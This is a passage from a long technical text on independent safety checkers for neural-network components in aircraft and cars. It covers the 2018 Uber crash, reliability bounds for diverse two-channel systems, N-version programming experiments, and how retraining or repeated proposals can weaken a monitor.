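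The network keeps the nose within the limit, and the checker confirms that it does. The checker would reach the same conclusion on any processor, with any power supply and with a perfect position sensor. A better defence is for someone to derive the checker's limit directly from the hazard, a wheel leaving the pavement, without first reading the network's requirements.

For the other items, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input data and a different computer. Aviation already does something similar for collision avoidance. Aircraft broadcast their own positions through a system called ADS-B, so a false or mistaken broadcast could mislead anyone who relied on it alone. Torens and colleagues explain that a drone may manoeuvre automatically around another aircraft only if a second sensor has confirmed the broadcast position. The two distances must agree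 to within a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres), and the drone must repeat the check every ten seconds.

Fenn and colleagues cite an argument by Jha, Rushby and Shankar that a monitor should use the main system's inputs rather than separate sensors, because the main system's perception will surely be better equipped. Sharing inputs may make the monitor more accurate, since a cheap second camera may capture less than the first, but a fault in the shared camera could then cause both to fail. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow designers to justify some dependence, provided they account for it when calculating how far to trust the combination.

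### The 2018 Uber crash

An independent checker also has to be switched on. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. The braking worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's automated system took over.

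In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board gives two reasons why Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving the car. The two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent a command to brake.

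Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

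Even then it didn't brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers had programmed the system to suppress emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't warn the operator when this second began. When the second ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the engineers had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the speed of a crash. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

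Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also close to 43 miles an hour, the highest at which Volvo's system could avoid a collision with a pedestrian or make it less severe. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a real car and a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

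The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of protection. Volvo's system had its own sensors and software, so it was unlikely to make the same mistakes as Uber's in classifying the woman. But the two systems used the same radio frequencies and brakes, and the engineers dealt with both conflicts by switching off the checker.

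Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's braking then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

### What separation costs

A separate checker adds a computer, a power supply, sensors and wiring, which add weight, use electricity and can break. If the network's board and the checker's board each fail once in 10,000 hours, and either failure halts the aircraft, board failures will halt it about once in 5,000 hours.

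Separation also adds delay, because data have to travel between the computers. In addition, measurements from different sensors rarely refer to the same instant. In the collision-avoidance rules that Torens and colleagues describe, the broadcast position and the second sensor's measurement may be up to 250 milliseconds apart. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots get 77 metres closer in that time, so the rules have to allow for an apparent disagreement of that size. Fenn and colleagues warn that a neural network on specialised hardware may process its inputs faster than a conventional monitor is designed for, so the monitor may compare the output with the wrong inputs.

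The more a checker's sensors differ from the network's, the more often the checker and the network will disagree when nothing is wrong. Designers can require a disagreement to persist before the checker acts, but the delay uses up time that the recovery may need. Uber's one-second suppression was a drastic version of this compromise, and at 43 miles an hour the car covered about 19 metres in that second.

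Finally, two controllers may give conflicting commands. One simple rule is to follow whichever command brakes harder, but then the car brakes at every false alarm, which is dangerous with a lorry close behind. Uber and Volvo made the priority depend on the circumstances, which avoids this problem but is harder to verify. Both controllers' commands also pass through the component that applies the rule, so if it fails, neither may be able to stop the car.

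## How much risk reduction a checker can be credited with

A separate checker is worth adding only if it makes dangerous failures much rarer. Engineers find it hard to estimate the reduction because the failures that matter most are too rare to measure by counting.

### The limit on testing

The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. If there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and each occurs at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would average about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

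Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of passing:

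e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.01, so t = 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours

That is about 525,000 years for one system, or 52 years for 10,000 copies running day and night, without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

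A checker seems to let engineers establish a low failure rate with far less testing. They could measure a modest failure rate for the network and another for the checker, then multiply the two.

### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a device fails when a randomly chosen situation requires it to act. Suppose each trip down the runway is a demand. The network goes dangerously wrong on one trip in 1,000, so its pfd is 10⁻³, and in tests the checker misses one dangerous situation in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 100,000 trips.

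The calculation is right only if the checker also misses one in 100 of this particular network's failures. If the network fails mostly at dusk on a wet runway, when the checker's own camera works poorly, the checker may miss half of those failures, and the accident rate would then be one in 2,000.

Engineers once hoped to get unrelated failures through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. Three versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show how much the system's failure rate depends on whether the failures are unrelated. If each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second, the system would fail about 10⁻⁸ times an hour with unrelated failures, but the rate could be as high as 10⁻² an hour with related ones.

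Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

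Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent failures would produce about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than these totals suggest. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

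Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear.

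Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, published a model that explains why two programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are hard for any program to handle correctly. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 1% of trips are hard. On these the network and the checker each fail 10% of the time, and on all other trips neither fails. Each has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, so multiplying the two pfds predicts that both fail on 10⁻⁶ of trips. Both actually fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of trips, which is 100 times as many, even though neither failure influences the other on any particular hard trip.

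### What diversity still achieves

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to cover teams that use different methods. The chance that both channels fail on the same demand becomes

pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each method produces a channel that fails in a given situation. Their covariance is positive if the two methods' channels tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if they tend to fail in different ones. For example, if the network can fail only on trips at dusk, and the checker only on midday trips beside a hangar that blocks satellite signals, the two never fail on the same trip. The system then fails less often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts. A checker that uses different sensors for a different job is therefore more promising than a second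 version of the same program. However, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, engineers rarely know the covariance for their particular system.

Littlewood and Rushby nevertheless think that people have judged software diversity too harshly. Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown for very many hours, apparently without a critical failure where diversity was in use. Knight and Leveson warned that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence theory predicts, but they did not claim that the method never works. Some of its supporters attacked their experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accuse those supporters of making inaccurate statements about it. The participant with the most experience of real-time programming also wrote a program with several faults that others shared, which is evidence against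 the natural criticism that students make unusual mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

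This is a useful gain, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one failure per trio. The benefit was also very uneven. The 5,452 trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, more than the 387 of a typical single program. An engineer who picked three of these programs would therefore probably have got an excellent system, but might have got one no better than a single program, and a short test might not have shown which.

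Testing a particular pair for longer helps less than one might expect. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independence would imply joint failures at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint failure rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures.

### A bound for a checker that may be perfect

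Littlewood and Rushby avoid the unknown covariance by estimating the probability that the checker has any fault that could make it miss a danger, rather than how often it would miss one.

The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two shutdown systems. The main one contained about 100,000 lines of software, so assessors did not think anyone could plausibly claim that the software was correct. They required only a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and someone might reasonably have argued that it had no design faults.

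Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the component's pfd and p_B the probability that the checker is imperfect. For the centreline system, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the network steers safely on a trip, there is no accident.
2. If the network fails but the checker is perfect, the checker catches the failure and there is again no accident.
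3. An accident therefore requires the network to fail and the checker to be imperfect.
4. An imperfect checker might still catch most failures, but the argument assumes the worst, that it catches none.
5. Given p_A, learning that the checker has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether the network will fail on this trip. The chance of both is therefore p_A × p_B.

The result is

system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B

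If the network fails on one trip in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

The fifth step fails for an ordinary pfd because a hard trip makes both channels more likely to fail. But whether the checker contains a fault depends on its design, so it is the same on every trip, however hard.

The 10⁻⁵ figure averages two very different possibilities. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips. If accidents occurred at random on one trip in 100,000, the fleet would have about ten. Under the bound, there is instead a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of up to about 1,000, though people would presumably stop using the system long before there were that many. A regulator who approves 100 such systems should expect about one to have a faulty checker. Rushby makes the same point about aircraft in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA)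 Safety Critical Systems* (2018). If regulators are 90% confident that each of ten aircraft types has fault-free software, they should expect one type to have faults.

The bound needs several assumptions:

- **Testing:** the trips used to estimate p_A are representative of real use, and the testers can tell when the network has failed.
- **Safety limit:** the checker enforces the limit that really keeps the aircraft safe. A checker that perfectly enforces the wrong limit doesn't count as perfect.
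- **Whole checker:** perfection covers the checker's full design, including how it senses the aircraft's position, and the recovery always works once the checker starts it.
- **Separation:** the network can't stop or bypass the checker. Littlewood and Rushby also leave hardware breakdowns out of the basic calculation, so engineers must add them.
- **Known values:** p_A and p_B are fixed numbers that the assessor knows.

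A checker on a moving aircraft runs continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby also derive a version of the bound for failure rates. If the network fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and p_B is 10⁻⁴, the bound on the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the target for airliners. This excludes failures of anything the network and checker share. Demonstrating the network's rate with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies running in parallel could complete in about six months.

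False alarms need a separate calculation because they come from the checker alone, so a more reliable network doesn't reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a designer needs either strong evidence that the checker won't cause false alarms or a recovery action that does little harm.

### When the same doubt affects both numbers

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same unknown may affect both. For example, an assessor might think it equally likely that the developers did or did not understand how aircraft behave on a wet runway.

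| Case | p_A | p_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understood it | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| They did not | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The averages of p_A and p_B are the same as before, but the average product is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice what the assessor gets by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of that average product comes from the bad case, where both numbers are high. The bound still holds in each case separately, so the error comes entirely from multiplying two averages that depend on the same doubt.

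An assessor could in theory write down how likely every combination of p_A and p_B is, but few could defend such a list. Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all the shared doubt into one number, C, the probability that some common mistake defeats both channels. They assume that if the mistake exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

where p_A and p_B are now the averages if there is no common mistake. With C at 10⁻⁵ and the earlier values, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby regard such limits as a way to stop C from becoming unrealistically small. But C can then dominate the result. If engineers improved both channels until p_A × p_B was 10⁻⁸, the system's pfd would fall only from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵.

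Littlewood and Rushby's example of a mistake shared by a system and its monitor is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines over Europe in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but the one it chose couldn't send commands. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, and this disabled both the pumping and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would have had a checker monitor how fuel was distributed among the tanks, a property that comes from the aircraft's safety needs rather than the fuel computers' requirements.

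Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, give a rule that doesn't require the assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B to be independent, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁸. The rule doesn't limit how bad the system could be within the remaining 15% of doubt, so it can't supply an average accident rate.

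### Who checks the checker

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 representative trips without a failure support a p_A of about 10⁻³. Showing 10⁻⁵ for the whole system by testing alone would take 300,000 trips. With the checker, the assessor can skip the other 297,000 trips but has to believe that the checker is 99% likely to be perfect.

That belief can't come from test results alone, because a million passed tests may show that a checker rarely fails, but not that it never will. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a precise specification, confidence that it captures the real safety limit, a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it, and thorough review. They see developers' work under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as a way to gather this kind of evidence. So p_B is an assessor's judgement of how well people did their work, and someone has to sign off on it.

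A checker therefore moves most of the need for attestation to a smaller program rather than removing it. It also makes the sign-off last longer, because retraining the network changes p_A but not p_B if the checker stays the same.

Adding more checkers would be a poor answer to the objection that if engineers can't trust the network without a checker, they can't trust the checker without another one, and so on. Suppose two checkers each have a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the same reviewers approved both, or both enforce the same misunderstood limit, the chance that both are imperfect could be as high as 1%, so the second one might add nothing.

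The checker needs a different kind of evidence from the network, and this evidence is available only because the checker is small. The centreline checker has to compare an estimated position with a threshold and switch to braking. Engineers can specify exactly what it should do and prove that it does so for every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test. They can't do that for the network. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. A checker gives them a chance to do this for the part that matters most.

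This reply holds only to the extent that the checker is small. The comparison with 5.5 metres takes one line of code, but the checker also relies on a position sensor, a map, a braking system and the assumptions that produced the threshold. A proof about the program covers none of these, just as a proof that the MCAS software met its requirements would not have revealed that the requirements were dangerous.

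The value of p_B is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience estimating this probability and that they have little idea what assessors would choose in practice. As with assurance levels, there is no accepted way to convert rigour into a number. Assessors could build a record by counting how many supposedly perfect checkers later turn out to have faults. This would take hundreds of checkers and many years, but it is far more practical than waiting for accidents that occur at a rate of one in a billion hours.

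### A checker with noisy sensors

A checker can have flawless software and still act on a wrong interpretation of its data. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which triggered an automatic reset of the aircraft's electronics. The roll rates were real, but the monitor worked as its designers intended, because they considered such values physically implausible and treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection.

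Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the idea of perfection does not apply to the link between a sensor reading and the event it is meant to detect. Sensors work better in some situations than in others, so the link's reliability varies from one demand to the next, as the network's does.

Their reasoning can still be extended to a checker with imperfect sensors. Let m be the chance that the sensors mislead an otherwise perfect checker on a trip when the network has failed. An accident now requires the network to fail and either the checker to be imperfect or its sensors to mislead it, so

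system pfd ≤ p_A × (p_B + m)

| p_A | p_B | m | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 30% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the sensors mislead the checker on 2% of the network's failures, engineers gain little by proving the checker's software correct, because reducing p_B from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ lowers the bound only from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

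The value of m also brings back the original problem, because it has to describe the trips on which the network fails. A camera that misses obstacles mainly in rain will have a high m if the network also fails mainly in rain. Designers can reduce m by choosing a sensor with different weaknesses from the network's and by allowing for the sensor's errors. For example, the threshold of 5.5 metres allows for a position error of 1 metre, so only larger errors that could hide a dangerous drift count towards m. Darkness doesn't affect satellite signals, so there is some reason to expect that these errors are no more common when the network fails at night. The argument is much weaker for the edge-detection checker, which uses the same kind of picture as the network.

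### A checker that is itself learned

If the checker is a neural network that interprets pictures, there is almost certainly some picture that would make it miss a danger. Its p_B is then close to 1, and the bound shows only that the system is no worse than the network being checked would be on its own.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" checker. Rushby uses a similar term for software whose remaining faults have only a tiny probability of causing failures. This could help with a simple program that may have one very obscure fault, but it does little for a learned checker. If engineers can claim only a small pfd for the checker, then to support a system pfd of 10⁻⁵ without assuming independence, they would have to show that the checker alone fails on no more than one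 demand in 100,000, which takes as much testing as showing it for the whole system.

A learned checker may still catch most of the network's errors, but engineers have to measure this directly. To be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures, they need to see it catch about 300 failures without a miss. A network that fails on one trip in 1,000 takes about 300,000 trips to produce that many. Engineers would need the same number of trips to show a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the complete system without any argument about the checker.

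They could collect failures faster by causing them on purpose, as Cofer's team did when it trained a network on pictures from the wrong time of day. The result would depend on whether the artificial failures resemble real failures in service, which a reviewer again has to judge.

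## When the learned component is retrained or tries again

Developers usually change a learned component after its release. If the centreline network performs badly in low sun, they add low-sun pictures to its training set and train a new network. The signature on the old network doesn't cover the new one, so somebody has to decide how much of the review to repeat. Engineers also need to know whether the unchanged checker works as well with the new network as it did with the old one.

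Suppose the old network fails 100 times in 100,000 trips. Ninety failures happen in low sun, where a satellite-navigation checker catches them. The other ten happen beside a hangar that blocks the satellite signals, so the checker misses them and they cause ten accidents. The checker therefore catches 90% of the failures. Retraining then cuts the low-sun failures to ten but leaves the hangar failures unchanged. The network is now five times as reliable, but the aircraft is no safer because there are still ten accidents. An engineer who still trusted the 90% figure would expect only two accidents from the remaining 20 failures. If retraining had also raised the hangar failures to 15, the network would still be four times as reliable as the old one, but accidents would have risen by half.

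### A better driver with a less effective monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a 2022 paper for the computer-safety conference SAFECOMP, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this can happen in practice. They used the open-source driving simulator CARLA, where a single neural network turned sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor was a conventional program with its own LiDAR sensor. It tracked objects ahead, compared their distance and relative speed with the car's braking distance, and triggered emergency braking if a crash was imminent.

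The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios covered every combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

In each scenario, the network first drove alone until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same actions with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms and had no effect, because needless braking might have stopped the dangerous situation from arising at all. Terrosi and colleagues define coverage as the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevents, so

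crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table gives the results for two of the four traffic levels.

| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
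| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km, network alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

At every traffic level, C5 was the safest driver on its own, but with the monitor the car crashed more often under C5 than under C2. The difference was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and reused it for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels, when the actual average was 0.174.

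At these rates, C2 alone would crash 500 times over 1,000 kilometres of default traffic, and the monitor would prevent 380 of those crashes and miss 120. C5 would crash 290 times, and the monitor would prevent about 165 and miss 125. Training had removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but none of the improvement was in the number it missed. With twice as many vehicles, the missed crashes rose from about 173 with C2 to 204 with C5. Removing old mistakes can lower the monitor's coverage but can't add missed crashes, so C5 must also have made some kinds of mistake more often than C2 did.

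The study shows that the effect is possible, and Terrosi and colleagues claim no more than that. Their car crashed every few kilometres, and the five versions came from one course of training, so the results are weak evidence about a mature vehicle. The 4% rise in default traffic could easily be chance, though the fall in coverage is much larger and appears at all four levels. The test also didn't count any harm from false alarms. The monitor raised them in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, at ten steps a second, so on a real road it would have repeatedly braked for no reason.

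Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the component and monitor together after every change to the component. For the centreline system, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 trips, or 15,000 hours. A hundred simulators could finish in about six days, but nobody could run that many trips on a real runway for every new version.

A later survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), also recommends evaluating a monitor inside the system it protects, partly because simulations have revealed safety violations that separate tests of the component missed. It describes experiments that run the same driving scenarios with and without a monitor to count the dangerous errors the monitor prevents and the times it intervenes needlessly.

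Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts in training. The earlier *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) suggests how it could. In its design, a neural controller keeps learning while a backup controller is in charge. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the backup took over in 456 and the neural controller received about 71,000 updates. When tested alone on 1,000 runs, the neural controller then met the condition for switching to the backup in eight, down from 100. But every update came after the system had already switched, and a failure that the monitor misses causes no switch and so provides no training. This is harmless if the monitor misses nothing, but otherwise training concentrates on the failures that the backup already handles.

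### Trying again after a refusal

A component can also defeat a checker without retraining, by trying more than once. Some planners generate many possible actions and carry out the first one the checker accepts. Synergistic Simplex, the car design that requests a new plan after refusing an unsafe one, also allows repeated attempts.

Wan and colleagues show what this does to a checker that tests each proposal separately. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, every proposal in a certain situation is unsafe, and the checker's errors are independent. It refuses all of k proposals with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the chance that it accepts at least one is

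1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each unsafe proposal independently has a 5% chance of passing the checker, the probability that at least one passes is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious or even know that the checker exists for this to happen. The 5% figure is correct for one proposal, but safety depends on whether any unsafe action gets through.

The result depends heavily on how the checker's errors are related.

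| Relation between the checker's errors | 1 proposal | 10 proposals | 50 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong about all the proposals or none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Its errors are independent | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Worst possible relation | 5% | 50% | 100% |

A LiDAR program that misses a low kerb will miss it for every path that crosses the kerb, so its errors resemble those in the top row. A checker that runs new random simulations for each proposal makes errors closer to those in the middle row.

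Engineers could make the test stricter. If the checker wrongly accepts only 0.5% of unsafe proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is at most 5%, whether or not its errors are correlated. But this requires a limit on the number of attempts, and a stricter test will usually refuse more safe actions.

### Certifying a set of actions in advance

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to decide what is allowed before looking at any proposal. The checker calculates a set of permitted actions. The system carries out a proposed action if it is in the set, and otherwise switches to the recovery function. An action is safe if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the recovery function able to take over. Engineers then have to control only the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

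Suppose the checker estimates that the aircraft is between 3 and 5 metres to the left of the centreline. It calculates that steering 1 to 8 degrees to the right would be safe from every position in that range. The network may then propose 50 angles, but the checker permits only those between 1 and 8 degrees to the right. It can permit an unsafe angle only if the position estimate is wrong, and extra proposals don't make that more likely.

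The theorem has one part about a single decision and another about a whole operation. For a single decision, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal is never more than the chance that the set of permitted actions contains an unsafe one, whatever makes the proposals. This is because the system carries out only proposals from that set. No smaller upper limit would hold for every proposer, because a proposer might choose an unsafe action every time the set contains one.

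Over an operation with T decisions, the bound is

chance of breaking a safety limit ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱ₁ is the highest chance that the set contains an unsafe action at the first decision, and so on for later decisions. The term η is the highest chance that the engineers' advance argument for the system's safety, including its recovery function, fails. No term describes the network, so the bound stays the same if developers retrain or replace the network, even in the middle of a trip.

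The guarantee requires the no-bypass rule, and it also requires that the network cannot enlarge the permitted set by supplying unverified information. For example, it fails if the checker waives its test whenever the network outputs high confidence. Synergistic Simplex has a similar problem, because its safety layer brakes less when the network's lane boundaries place an obstacle in another lane. The theorem would cover that design only if the permitted actions were safe for any boundaries the network supplied.

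For the recovery function, engineers must show in advance that the system stays within its limits as long as it carries out only safe proposals or switches to recovery after a series of sound decisions. The theorem assumes they have done this and gives no method for it.

Adding up the risk of every decision can make the bound useless. A checker that decides ten times a second makes 1,800 decisions in a three-minute trip. If each permitted set has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing an unsafe action, the sum is 1.8, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a single statement about the whole trip, such as a 99.9% chance that the aircraft's true position always stays within the range the checker calculates. If the checker then derives the permitted actions by a fixed rule that adds no error of its own, the bound is only 0.001 + η.

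That statement has to cover everything the checker estimates. If the checker gives separate 95% ranges for position, heading and speed, and their errors are independent, all three ranges contain the true values only about 86% of the time. With 13 such ranges, the figure falls to 51%.

### Why the theorem doesn't contradict the simulation

Under the theorem, retraining can't weaken the guarantee, but in the simulation retraining led to more crashes. Both results are correct because the simulated monitor never had the guarantee. Its coverage was an average over the crashes of one particular network, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for every network. With C2, the monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes, and a network that produced only those kinds of crash would reduce the monitor's coverage to zero.

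Like the bound for a checker that may be perfect, the guarantee doesn't depend on which failures the network produces. Engineers who know only a checker's average performance don't have this guarantee and need to repeat the joint tests.

It is difficult to set a limit that holds for every network, because the network influences what the checker's sensors encounter. Suppose engineers measured satellite positioning errors while the old network was steering, and it kept well away from the hangar. If the new network passes close to the hangar, where the signals are poor, the measured error range no longer applies. Wan and colleagues warn that ranges fitted to one controller's journeys don't by themselves support a claim about every controller. Engineers would need an error range that holds everywhere the aircraft could go. A wider range leaves fewer actions that are safe from every position the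 aircraft might be in, so it would stop more often.

A new network can change how often the aircraft stops even when the bound holds. If the network keeps proposing angles outside the permitted set, the recovery function keeps taking over.

The guarantee also lapses if the vehicle changes in a way the checker doesn't allow for. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle steering around ten round obstacles. A shield kept its distance from each obstacle above its braking distance:

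braking distance = mv²/(2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If the braking force falls by half, the braking distance doubles, so a shield that still uses the old value intervenes too late.

The researchers trained the controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the force from 0.5 to 3.5. With the original shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. Updating the shield's values eliminated collisions throughout the tested range, even without retraining the controller. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. In many settings, also retraining the controller made little further difference to how well the vehicle performed its task. Worn brakes or a heavier load may therefore require a new review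 of the checker even if the developers haven't changed the network.

### Signing off changes before they happen

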